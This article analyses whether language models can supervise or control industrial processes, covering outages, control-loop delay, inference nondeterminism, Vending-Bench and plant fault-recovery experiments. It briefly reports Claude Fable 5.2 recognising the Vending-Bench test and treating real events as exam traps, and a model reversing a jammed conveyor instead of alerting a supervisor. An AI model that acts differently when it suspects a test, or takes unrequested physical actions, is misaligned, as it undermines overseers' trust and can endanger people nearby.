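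ETV Bharat's *Microsoft ‘deeply sorry’ For Outage That Affected Millions Of Customers And Partners* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Microsoft denied that AI or agents were involved in the outage. Microsoft sells AI agents and so has an interest in that conclusion, but it gave a specific explanation and admitted to inadequate testing.

Much less is known about JPMorgan's outage. The bank blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems" and found no evidence of an attack, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. Other banks saw delays only in transactions that involved JPMorgan. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* repeats a Fox Business report in which an FBI official traced the bug to a software release earlier that day. If this is right, the incident resembles Knight's bad update, but the bank's statement is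 too brief to confirm it. The statement also doesn't explain how the bug got into the code, so a mistake by an AI coding tool can't be ruled out, though there is no public evidence of one.

### Controllers that learn

Specialised machine learning sits between fixed logic and language models. Engineers can limit the valve adjustments of the Yokogawa controller in Japan, for instance, just as they limit a PI controller's output. Once training ends, the same input normally gives the same result. But the rule that turns measurements into adjustments comes from training rather than from an engineer, usually as a large set of numbers that people can't read the way they read code.

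Learned behaviour can fail under distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those the model was trained or tested on. Suppose a model predicts the power a pump needs, which rises with the cube of the flow. Its training data cover only flows between 80 and 100 percent of the maximum. A straight line that matches the true curve at both ends of this range stays within 4 percent of the true power between them. At half the maximum flow, the pump needs 12.5 percent of full power, but the line predicts minus 22 percent. Real models usually fit more flexible curves, but many neural networks also extrapolate in roughly straight lines beyond their training data.

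An absurd value like minus 22 percent is easy to catch, but at 70 percent flow the line gives a plausible 27 percent of full power when the pump needs 34. With only a few measurements, engineers can guard against this by checking that each one is within the range of the training data and switching to a fallback if it isn't. The check gets harder with more inputs, because each measurement can be within range even when the combination is new.

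A fatal road accident shows how machine-learned components and fixed rules can fail together. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unidentified object. Each time the label changed, the program discarded her earlier positions, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. The designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. Either better recognition or a better rule for handling uncertain labels would have helped.

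### What happens when no rule fits

When fixed logic has no rule for a case, it typically stops, holds its last output or raises an alarm. Designers can also build in a safe position, for example with a spring that closes a fuel valve if the control signal disappears. These responses are often inconvenient, but operators can know about them beforehand and practise for them.

Fixed logic doesn't by itself determine how a program fails. The programs at NATS and Knight both met situations their designers hadn't foreseen. NATS' software stopped because its designers had included a check that failed when the route made no sense. Knight's program had no working check on the total it had traded, so it kept trading at computer speed.

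| | Fixed logic | Specialised machine learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Selected measurements or data fields | Selected measurements or images | Any text, including alarms, manuals and logs |
| Output | Commands within set limits | Usually a number or a label for one task | Any text, which other software turns into commands |
| Source of behaviour | Rules written by people | Training for one task | General training plus the text in the prompt |
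| Same input, same output | Yes | Usually, once training ends | Not guaranteed, though settings can reduce the variation |
| Main way to check it | Read the code, test it, sometimes prove properties | Test across the expected operating range | Test a sample of possible situations |
| Response to an unforeseen case | Stops, holds, raises an alarm or applies the wrong rule | Often gives an ordinary-looking output that may be wrong | May find a suitable response, ask for help or propose a plausible mistake |

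A language model can produce an output for almost any text, including a flight plan with two identical waypoint names, without a specific rule for that case. This makes it more flexible than NATS' software. It could detect the duplicate and refer the route to a person for checking, but it could also choose the wrong waypoint and produce a plan that looks valid. An engineer can instruct the model to stop when it is uncertain, but this works only if the model detects its uncertainty, whereas a fixed check on the order of the waypoints needs no such detection.

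## Can a language model keep a process steady in normal running?

Most of the time nothing in a plant is broken, and its controllers only have to cancel small disturbances, such as a cold draught or a change in the raw material. This requires speed, numerical accuracy and repeatability. Conventional controllers have had all three for decades, so a language model starts at a disadvantage here.

### Why a late correction makes things worse

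Suppose a controller keeps the level in a tank steady by adjusting the inflow valve. Engineers call this an integrating process, because the level adds up every past imbalance between inflow and outflow. Let y be the height of the level above its setpoint, in centimetres. Each percentage point of valve opening changes the level by k centimetres per second, and the controller closes the valve by K percentage points for each centimetre of error. If measuring, deciding and moving the valve take T seconds in total, then

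rate of change of y at time t = −K·k·y(t − T)

At the edge of stability, the water level keeps swinging without the swings growing or shrinking, following y = sin(ωt), where ω measures how fast it swings. This wave satisfies the equation when the delay is a quarter of a cycle (ω·T = π/2) and ω = K·k, so K·k·T = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings die out if K·k·T is below this value and grow if it is above. Because of the delay, the controller is still responding to the lowest level when the water rises past its setpoint, so it adds water fastest just when it should stop.

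K·k can be as high as 15.7 per second with a delay of 0.1 seconds, but only 0.079 per second with a delay of 20 seconds, which is 200 times lower. If k is 0.05, the fast controller could move the valve through its whole range in response to an error of about 3 millimetres. The slow one could move it by at most 1.6 percentage points per centimetre of error. Engineers stay well below both limits in practice, but the 200-fold ratio remains.

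Delay also determines how far a disturbance moves the level before the controller responds. If a surge raises the level by half a centimetre per second, the water rises 0.05 centimetres before the fast controller's first correction and 10 centimetres before the slow one's. A better algorithm can't prevent this unless it forecasts the surge. If a language model takes a new reading only after finishing its last answer, the limit is tighter still. K·k·T must stay below 1, because each command remains in force until the next one is ready.

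A language model that takes 20 seconds to respond is too slow for control loops that act within milliseconds, such as those in motor drives, and for most flow and pressure loops, which must respond within seconds. Room temperatures, levels in large tanks and the composition of a distillation column change over minutes, so speed alone doesn't rule out using a model to control them.

The most capable models can take much longer than 20 seconds to start responding. Claude Fable 5.2, released by Anthropic in November 2026, leads a widely used index of model capability. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements in which the model took more than four minutes to produce its first token. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic sells a mode that is 2.5 times as fast for double the price. If that mode shortened the wait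 by the same factor, the wait would still be about a minute and a half.

Smaller models, or models that reason less before answering, respond sooner. But written reasoning removed the instability in Rosenthal's distillation tests, so an engineer who switches reasoning off to save time may get worse commands.

### Two heaters and a fan

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds a third term to the PI rule described earlier, which responds to how fast the error is changing. This term lets the controller reduce its output before a temperature overshoots its setpoint.

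*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) compared language models with a PID controller on laboratory equipment with two small heaters, and on a simulated copy of the heaters. The controller had to keep the average temperature of the two heaters at a target while a fan constantly cooled one of them. The model received the temperatures and the heaters' physical properties, then proposed a power setting for each heater. Validators checked whether the proposal would bring the average closer to the target and stay within the power limits, and returned it for revision if not.

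| Controller | Average error on real heaters (degrees) | Average error in simulation (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not reported | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | not reported | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | not reported | 2.12 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that performance was similar to PID is fair for the real heaters, where GPT-3.5's error was about a third larger than the PID controller's and room conditions varied between runs, but generous for the simulation, where the best language model's error was three times as large. The simulation also paused the heaters for 30 seconds while the model worked, so the simulated errors leave out most of the harm that delay would do.

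On the real heaters, the model took 34 seconds on average to produce a command, and 73 seconds at worst. In simulation, the average was 12 seconds and the worst case 93. Vyas and Mercangöz explain that the real heaters kept warming while the model was calculating. The new readings then conflicted with the model's predictions, which led to more rounds of correction and a longer delay. A PID controller avoids this delay because its calculation takes the same negligible time whatever the readings are.

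Some of the models' errors were mistakes in physics. In one case the model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. In another it ignored the heat that escapes into the room. When a model had to forecast a heater's temperature in steps up to 30 seconds ahead, its final value was 3.3 degrees too high, and it predicted a rise between the first and last steps about seven times the true one. Engineers can avoid this weakness by having the model call a simulator instead of doing the calculation in text.

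All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones are much better at mathematics and would probably make fewer such mistakes, but PID already does this job almost perfectly with a few lines of arithmetic, so a better model could improve on it only slightly.

The same paper tested a task closer to supervision, using finite-state machines. These are maps of the conditions a system can be in and the permitted moves between them, such as from "pump failed" to "standby pump running". The models had to find a route from a fault to normal operation on randomly generated maps with 4 to 25 states, with up to five chances to correct an invalid route. There were 20 maps of each size.

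Averaged across map sizes, GPT-4o's first route was valid 93 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini's 84 percent, and both always produced a valid route after corrections. Llama 3.2, a small model with about 3 billion parameters, improved only from 53 to 61 percent with corrections. It often failed because it repeated a route that the validator had already rejected. GPT-4o took about three to four seconds per map, while Llama took up to 37 seconds on the largest maps.

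A standard search program solves every such map without error and in far less time. The result therefore shows that a model with a validator can follow a map of permitted moves, but it gives no reason to prefer the model when the map already exists.

### A small model trained for one job

If large models are too slow, an engineer might train a small one and run it on site. In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow a short table of heating rules for a simulated room. At each step, the model chose strong cooling, cooling, no action, heating or strong heating, based on the temperature and its own previous action.

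Over 30 runs of 500 steps each, the model's choices matched the rules 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 39.5 percent for the untrained version. On a separate set of 1,500 cases, the small model scored 96.7 percent, GPT-4o 93.1 percent and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 98.5 percent. The small model was also the fastest, averaging 3.8 seconds per decision, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4o and 6.3 for DeepSeek-V3.

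These results are weaker evidence for autonomous control than they seem. At every step, the validator works out the correct action from the rules and compares it with the model's choice. If they differ, a second model writes a hint and the first tries again. After a fixed number of failures, the heater receives the validator's answer instead. The rules could therefore run the room without either model, faster and with 100 percent agreement. Wang and colleagues present the work as a step towards controllers that people can reconfigure in ordinary language, which would be useful, but the experiment tests rules already written as code.

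In one test, they renamed the unit of heating power in the commands from Q to F, which wouldn't affect an ordinary program if the change were applied consistently. The model used the new label correctly, but its agreement with the rules was only 74.1 percent. The room still stayed within its target range 95 percent of the time, because it warms and cools slowly enough to absorb an occasional wrong choice. The same errors could have caused a shutdown in a process with less tolerance for them.

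Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no physical equipment and measured only the average response time. The slowest responses matter more than the average in a control loop.

### The same question can get a different answer

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of the variation to the way servers group requests.

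Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs billions of such additions. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds the numbers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may change.

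Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

So a plant that uses a shared cloud model could get a different command depending on how busy the provider's other customers are. Nothing comparable affects a PI controller's calculation, so this meets the first condition for a new failure mode, which is that conventional automation lacks the mechanism.

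The fix is to make the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an early version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a method with less overhead, which checks the fast answer against a repeatable calculation and redoes it where they differ. The paper describes exact repeatability as a tractable engineering problem. That seems right for a company that runs its own model, but a customer of a cloud service depends on the provider to offer repeatability.

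*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measures how often batching, or processing requests together, changes the token a model chooses. In a small model, batching 32 requests changed 62 of 32,640 choices (0.19 percent). At that rate, a 100-token answer has about a 17 percent chance of at least one change, though many changes would affect only the wording. All 62 changes occurred where the two leading tokens were nearly tied. A simple question about a column in normal running may produce few near-ties, which may explain why Rosenthal's ten repeat runs matched so closely. Ambiguous situations, where an operator most wants a consistent answer, presumably produce more near-ties.

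Training the model to widen the gap between its two highest scores reduced the share of differing answers on maths problems from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, but lowered accuracy by one to three points. More precise arithmetic eliminated the changes in a test of 32,640 choices, but needed roughly twice the memory and computation.

The study's most useful finding for engineers is that a model that gives repeatable scores at one input length may not do so at another. With inputs of 512 tokens, batching had no effect on the scores at any batch size tested. With inputs of 384 tokens, it altered the scores slightly at about 54 percent of steps for two of the three batch sizes. An engineer who tested only at 512 tokens would conclude that the model was perfectly repeatable, but its scores could still vary when it was given a shorter list of alarms. The study used one small model on one type of chip, so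 the exact lengths would differ elsewhere.

Engineers can respond to variation by repeating each test, but ruling out rare failures takes many repeats. If 1,000 independent repeats produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For a supervisor that decides every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, that rate would mean more than 300 failures a year. Repeats on a quiet test server may not be independent, because they could all add the numbers in the same order.

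Variation also makes faults harder to trace. After the British flight-plan failure, engineers could run the same plan through the same code and watch it stop again. With a language model, they can log the prompt and the answer, but if the model gives a harmless answer after a repair, they can't tell whether the repair worked or the model happened to pick the other option in a near-tie. To reproduce the fault, they would also need to preserve the model version and control how requests are batched.

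A language model that always gave the same answer to the same input could still be unpredictable. When a temperature reading changes by a tenth of a degree, a PI controller's output changes by a small amount that an engineer can calculate. A language model might always give one answer at 63.1 °C and a quite different one at 63.2 °C.

### Running for a year

A controller has to perform as well in its tenth month as on its first day. An agent that keeps a record of its own work is at particular risk of getting worse over time, because an early mistake stays in the text it reads later.

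Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench to test whether language models could keep a simulated vending-machine business running. The Decoder reported that in the original study, every model had runs in which it stopped running the business sensibly. Typically, an agent acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, then got stuck in a loop or gave up. This happened regardless of how much text the model could read at once, so a shortage of memory doesn't explain the failures.

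Recent models do far better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money, while suppliers overcharge or go out of business and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, and the best models worked at a steady rate all year with no sign of deterioration. This is good evidence that language models don't inevitably fail over long periods.

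However, a newer model can be less steady than the one it replaces. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, about $2,000 less than its predecessor, Opus 5. Andon Labs also notes that models misremember prices "all the time". In a plant, software should therefore supply current readings with every request so that the model doesn't rely on old ones.

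新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) ("AI runs a vending machine for a year, Claude guesses at the exam and comes 12th") reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in a simulated year of running a vending machine. The model recognised the test and recalled details of the paper describing it. It then treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers. Mistaking a real alarm for a drill in a factory would be more serious, but the vending results don't show that a model would do this.

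Mistakes also do less damage in a vending business, where a bad week lowers the final balance slightly, than in industry, where they can ruin a batch of chemicals or shut down a plant within an hour. Real customers can also be harder to deal with than simulated ones. When an earlier version of Claude ran a kiosk in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and lost its money, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

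Engineers can limit drift by giving the model a fresh prompt for each decision, as Rosenthal's software did every five minutes, so that a mistaken assumption can't carry over from one decision to the next. But the new prompt also lacks earlier events, such as a pump going for repair on Tuesday, unless other software records them and adds them.

### Leaving the fast loops alone

Supporters of language models in industry reasonably answer the argument about speed by proposing that the model supervise while a conventional loop controls the valve. Vyas and Mercangöz themselves favour this arrangement, concluding that PID remains the best choice where response time matters and that language models fit better as supervisors or advisers.

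This removes most of the speed limit. Suppose a column's purity takes 30 minutes to respond to a new target. A model that needs 20 seconds to choose the target adds about 1 percent to the total delay. If its answer is late or never arrives, the conventional loop holds the previous target. That is usually harmless in normal running, but in fault recovery even a supervisor may have only minutes to act.

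The outer loop can still become unstable, because choosing targets from measured results is itself feedback. A model that checks the purity every five minutes and sees no improvement might raise the target six times before the first change takes effect. Impatient human operators make the same mistake. Rosenthal's limiter reduces this risk by restricting how fast targets can move. An instruction to wait would also reduce it, provided the model follows it.

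The arrangement also doesn't correct a bad target, since a PID loop will hold a wrong temperature as precisely as a right one. In normal running, model predictive controllers already choose targets from explicit forecasts, using calculations that engineers can repeat. The case for adding a language model therefore rests mostly on abnormal situations, for which nobody has written a rule or drawn a map.

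## What does a language model do when a plant fault falls outside the procedures?

When equipment breaks in a way that no rule covers, a control room operator has to work out what happened. The operator reads the alarms and trends, consults diagrams and procedures, and tries to find a safe way to keep the plant running before an interlock shuts it down. Much of this work is interpreting documents and combining scattered evidence, which language models do well.

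### The argument for using a model

The knowledge needed to recover from a fault often exists even when nobody has prepared a response. In their tutorial on fault handling, Vyas and colleagues describe this knowledge as spread across piping diagrams, interlock lists, operating limits and informal notes. A model that can read all of these might find a remedy in seconds.

Suppose a reactor overheats although its cooling valve is already fully open. Calling for more cooling has no effect, but cutting the feed reduces the heat the reaction produces. A language model could propose this from general knowledge about reactors, even if nobody had written it down for that plant.

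Shutting the plant down whenever no rule applies is safer in principle, but Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, notes that a shutdown loses production and that accidents are concentrated in shutdowns and start-ups. An operator who keeps the plant within its limits avoids both the lost production and the risk of shutting down and restarting.

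The tutorial also identifies cases where a language model is the wrong tool, which are important for judging the experiments. Conventional software is sufficient if the existing rules already cover the problem, or if the possible faults are few enough for engineers to prepare a fixed response to each.

### Twenty fault scenarios in an acetone plant

The most detailed of these experiments is OperAItor, which uses the simulated acetone plant described earlier. Vyas and Mercangöz, of Imperial College London, built 20 scenarios from ten faults, including failed pumps, a biased pressure sensor, a leaking drum and a loss of cooling in the condenser, which turns vapour from the top of the distillation column back into liquid. Half the scenarios had one fault and half combined two or three. Any fault that would have stopped the plant lasted at least ten minutes beyond that point, so a model couldn't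 succeed just by waiting. Without a language model, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

Monitoring software first detected that something was wrong. A diagnosis step then ranked the likely faults, and other software looked up the related equipment, limits and possible remedies in a database of the plant. The language model used this information to write a plan of up to three commands. The model could change a setpoint or the feed rate, start a standby pump, request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. Software rejected any command that fell outside the permitted range or named equipment that didn't exist.

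Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of checking the plans that remained. The first added no further check. The second used another call to the same model to judge the plan. The third used a digital twin to simulate the next 30 minutes. The fourth used fixed rules to check that the model had cited real evidence, identified the hazard and followed the procedures. The fifth added a 30-minute simulation to those rules. A rejected plan went back to the model, which could make up to four proposals for each decision.

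The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. Each figure comes from 20 runs, which makes 500 in all.

| Model | No further check | Same model as judge | Digital twin | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
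| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the first row, the model could intervene every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, it acted when the fault appeared and again only after a new urgent alarm or pump failure. The two set-ups also used different diagnosis software, so the gap between the first two rows has more than one possible cause.

The plant stopped 18 times with no supervisor. With GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 or Mistral supervising, nearly every arrangement cut that to between five and eight. All three models cut it to seven when they acted only on new events, even without a further check.

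But much of the improvement came from simply starting a standby pump. In eight of the 18 scenarios that stopped the plant, the urgent fault was a failed pump with a working standby. A fixed rule that started the standby whenever the main pump failed would probably have kept the plant running in all eight. The other faults in those scenarios either never stop the plant on their own or take almost three hours to do so, and the benchmark removes them long before that. Vyas and Mercangöz didn't test such a rule, so their results don't show how much a language model adds to competent conventional automation.

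Three more scenarios involved slow faults in the reactor: a hydrogen vent that gradually lost capacity, a pressure sensor that read too low, and both together. These required adjustments that kept the reactor and the column in balance for hours, so success in them is better evidence of the models' ability.

Most arrangements failed in the remaining seven cases, which involved a leaking drum or lost condenser cooling. For the four with lost cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz later searched the permitted commands and found that no single command would have kept the plant within its limits. A combination of commands might have worked, but it would be unfair to count all four cases simply as the models' mistakes.

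Llama 3.2, the smallest model, did worst. Without a further check, it had 13 stops, and it issued no command in the four scenarios where the only fault was a failed pump. With the fixed rules, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes in all four, and its total number of stops fell to seven. The rules required the model to record its evidence and the procedures it had followed, and each rejection listed what was missing. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that this may have guided the model towards a usable command. If so, the rules helped more by instructing the model than by blocking its commands.

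Using the same model as both planner and judge raised the number of stops in two of the five campaigns, from 9 to 11 with GPT-5 nano and from 13 to 15 with Llama. With GPT-5 nano, the judge approved some plans that led to trips and rejected others that could have prevented them. A judge with the same training as the planner may well miss the same mistakes. But the judge made no difference with Qwen3 or Mistral, and GPT-5 nano's other campaign had one fewer stop.

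### The leaking drum

The scenario called S09 shows how a sensible-looking command can make a fault worse. The drum collects liquid from the condenser at the top of the column. One pump returns part of the liquid to the column, a flow called reflux, and another takes the rest away as distillate, which is mostly acetone. If M is the amount of liquid in the drum, then

rate of change of M = C − (R + D + L)

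C is the flow from the condenser, R is the reflux, D is the distillate and L is the leak. In normal running, R is 80.0 kilomoles an hour and D is 73.2, so with no leak, C must be 153.2 for the level to stay constant.

The leak starts 10 minutes into the scenario and drains 100 kilomoles an hour, or 1.67 a minute. Suppose the drum begins with 28 kilomoles, halfway between its low and high trip limits. The low limit is 10.59, so the drum can lose 17.4 kilomoles before the plant shuts down. If the other flows didn't change, the leak would cause a shutdown in about 10 minutes.

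The regulatory loop makes the drum last longer by cutting the distillate flow, D, as the level falls below its setpoint. Once D reaches zero, the drum loses only 100 − 73.2 = 26.8 kilomoles an hour. If the loop could make this cut instantly, the drum would last 39 minutes. In the simulation without a language model, it lasted about 36 minutes, and the plant stopped at minute 46.

GPT-5 nano, working without a further check, lowered the setpoint for the drum's level. The loop then didn't cut the distillate flow as it otherwise would have, so the pump kept removing liquid from a drum that was already losing it. The plant stopped at about minute 23, only 13 minutes after the leak began, which is close to the 10 minutes the equation gives if the distillate flow never falls.

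Lowering a target that the equipment can't reach is often good practice, and the same reasoning leads an operator to cut the feed to an overheating reactor. In the drum, though, the high setpoint made the loop hold back the distillate.

In the same scenario, the digital twin led to a better plan, which lowered the feed rate and raised the temperature target for the top of the column. The temperature loop responds to a higher target by returning less reflux, so more liquid stays in the drum. With no distillate and the condenser flow unchanged, cutting the reflux from 80 to 53.2 kilomoles an hour would have exactly balanced the leak. The drum kept enough liquid to last until the benchmark ended the leak.

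The benchmark counts this as a success, but a real plant manager might not. A leak of 100 kilomoles an hour releases almost six tonnes of highly flammable liquid, mostly acetone, every hour. Unless the liquid went somewhere safe, the right response would be to stop the plant quickly, and the early trip might have been the less dangerous outcome. S09 still shows that the model issued a command with the opposite of the effect it needed.

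This failure differs from that of a controller that can't correct a fault. Without the model, the regulatory loop couldn't stop the drum from draining, but it slowed the loss in a way that engineers could calculate beforehand, and an operator would have had about 36 minutes to find the leak. The model's command shortened that time by 23 minutes. It also narrowed the gap between the drum level and its setpoint on the operator's screen, and that gap is one of the clues that something is wrong.

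Conventional programs can do active harm too, as Knight Capital's forgotten trading function did. But that function could have been found in the code beforehand, whereas the model composed its command at run time from permitted actions and gave a justification for it. Engineers can list in advance what a level loop will do when a drum leaks, but not every plan a model might write. The mistake in S09 wasted time and reduced production, but the interlock still worked, so the plant was still protected.

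In another run, where the hydrogen vent was failing, GPT-5 nano's response caused harm that outlasted the fault. The model repeatedly reduced the feed and changed the pressure setpoint. The plant kept running during the fault, but these changes upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The reflux drum ran low, and the plant stopped at about minute 237, roughly 50 minutes after the vent had returned to normal. With the same model as judge, the plant stopped at about minute 246.

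Giving the models more information didn't reliably help. Vyas and Mercangöz reran six scenarios that GPT-5 nano had failed, adding descriptions of the control loops, an operating manual and explanations of how the process behaves. With the plant database available, between zero and four of every 12 runs avoided a stop. Without it, none of eight runs did. In several trials, both GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini proposed more reflux while the drum was emptying. Unlike in the light-curtain test described earlier, the models had the fact they needed and still chose a harmful command.

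### Real plants don't wait

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination of model, check and scenario only once, so a difference of one or two stops between arrangements could be chance, and the table can't show which check is best. All four action-writing models were also small, and stronger ones might have avoided some of the mistakes.

The simulation was paused while the models worked. Average decision times ranged from 8 seconds for GPT-5 nano without a further check to 405 seconds for Mistral with the digital twin. In a running plant, this difference could determine whether the standby pump starts in time. When the reflux pump fails, the plant stops just under seven minutes later, and in a separate test the monitoring software took two minutes to confirm this fault. If GPT-5 nano then took 8 seconds, the standby pump would start with several minutes to spare. If Mistral took 405 seconds,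 the pump would start almost two minutes too late, although the benchmark would record a success.

The digital twin in S09 could predict the effect of the leak only because it was an exact copy of the simulated plant at that moment, including the hidden fault. A real plant's twin is only approximate, and its operators may not know what has broken.

The number of plant stops is more informative than the reported savings. Agents with the three better models and some form of check recovered between $209,000 and $265,000 of a $399,000 loss, according to the paper's abstract. But each stop was assumed to cost $20,000, and these charges make up about 90 percent of the loss, so the savings mostly reflect the number of stops.

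### Unnecessary actions

An earlier experiment tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-4.1-mini, ten times on each fault, though on simpler equipment. The experiment, reported in *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, June 2026), simulated a mixing unit with four tanks and a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. Ordinary software located the fault, and the models chose a recovery route and the commands to carry it out.

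On the mixing unit, the models had to decide which pumps and valves to switch on. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs with a fault, and the older GPT-4o-mini in 41. GPT-4o-mini never left out a necessary pump or valve, but it switched on others that it shouldn't have. When the main pump was failing, its plan correctly avoided the pump, but its commands often started it anyway. In that scenario, 71 of its 184 activations were unnecessary, and only half the runs succeeded.

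It also responded to a faulty sensor by sending liquid through a bypass, even though the normal route still worked. Further attempts succeeded in only a third of the runs that needed correction. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback can fix an occasional mistake but not a misunderstanding that the model repeats.

The reactor required new targets for temperature, liquid level and feed. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and the older GPT-4o-mini in 23. GPT-4o-mini struggled most with a cooling valve stuck almost closed, solving it in four of ten runs and never recovering after its first attempt was rejected. GPT-4.1-mini solved that fault every time, usually after about two corrections. When deposits gradually reduced the reactor's cooling, GPT-4o-mini did slightly better, with nine successes to GPT-4.1-mini's eight.

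A run counted as a success only if the model's own plan passed the checks. If the model used up its attempts, a prepared fallback took over, and the run counted as a failure even if the reactor kept operating. The success rates therefore measure the models' ability to plan, and the whole system may have been safer than those rates suggest.

It is reasonable to expect further progress given the newer model's near-perfect results, but the researchers had already done much of an operator's job by finding the faulty component and giving the models a map of permitted routes. They didn't ask the models to find the fault because they expected that to need stronger open-ended reasoning than these models could provide.

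### A jammed conveyor

Tests at the University of Stuttgart compared how language models handled routine work and unexpected events. In *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (2024), Xia, Jazdi and colleagues connected the models to a small laboratory production line with conveyors, a robot arm and a storage station. Software turned sensor signals into a plain-English event log. Each model received this log, a description of the equipment, a list of the functions it could call and standard procedures for normal operation. It then returned a short reason and a command.

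The dissertation *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* reports results for 100 test cases. GPT-4o gave the expected command in every routine case but in only 41 percent of the exceptions, which included missing parts, failed sensors and abnormal requests. The published percentages imply that it got 13 of 32 exceptions right. Qwen2 7B, a much smaller model, got 69 percent of the exceptions right but only 63 percent of the routine cases, so doing well on routine cases doesn't predict doing well on exceptions.

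In one case, a conveyor failed to move forward. The model was expected to alert a supervisor, but it ran the belt backwards for two seconds to clear a possible jam. Human raters gave its reasoning three out of five. Reversing the belt might well have worked, and a human operator might have tried it. But it could also have damaged the machine or injured someone with a hand near the belt, and the model had no information about whether anyone was there.

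The test marked this answer wrong because it differed from the one expected command, regardless of the effect it would have had. So the 41 percent may understate how often GPT-4o would have given a useful answer. But the model could have called for help, and in this case it acted instead.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on pairs of events and correct commands collected from the system. GPT-4o's score on exceptions rose to 100 percent, and three of the other four models reached between 91 and 97 percent. The fifth, an older Mistral model, fell from 19 to 9 percent. These results are encouraging for a factory that can collect representative examples. They are weaker evidence about unforeseen faults, because the training examples and the tests came from the same production line and the same kind of event log. If the training examples included exceptions similar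 to those in the tests, the models were no longer dealing with anything new.

### Stronger models on a standard test plant

Alhazmi, who works for the Saudi chemical company SABIC, has tested more capable models. He used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have studied since 1993. The plant's reactor is unstable without control, and some disturbances push its pressure to the automatic shutdown limit even when the basic controllers are working.

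The study had 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise. In five, the basic controllers were enough and the model only had to avoid interfering. Another five would have tripped the plant, and three required a change in product grade that the basic controllers couldn't achieve. The models could adjust setpoints, activate protective functions that engineers had already built, run approved procedures, do nothing or order a controlled shutdown. They could also test an idea in a simulator that didn't include the disturbance.

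Basic control kept the plant within its limits in 24 of the 39 runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning at length, kept it within them in all 39. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the same for about 7 cents a run, compared with $2.32 for Sonnet, and GLM-5.2 succeeded in 37 runs. Unlike the plant in OperAItor, this one kept running while the model worked. In one example, the command took effect three minutes after the alarm.

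These are the best results for language models in any of the fault tests described here, but they cover few dangerous cases. Success in all 15 runs that would have tripped is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Even that limit assumes the runs were independent, but they were three versions each of five scenarios.

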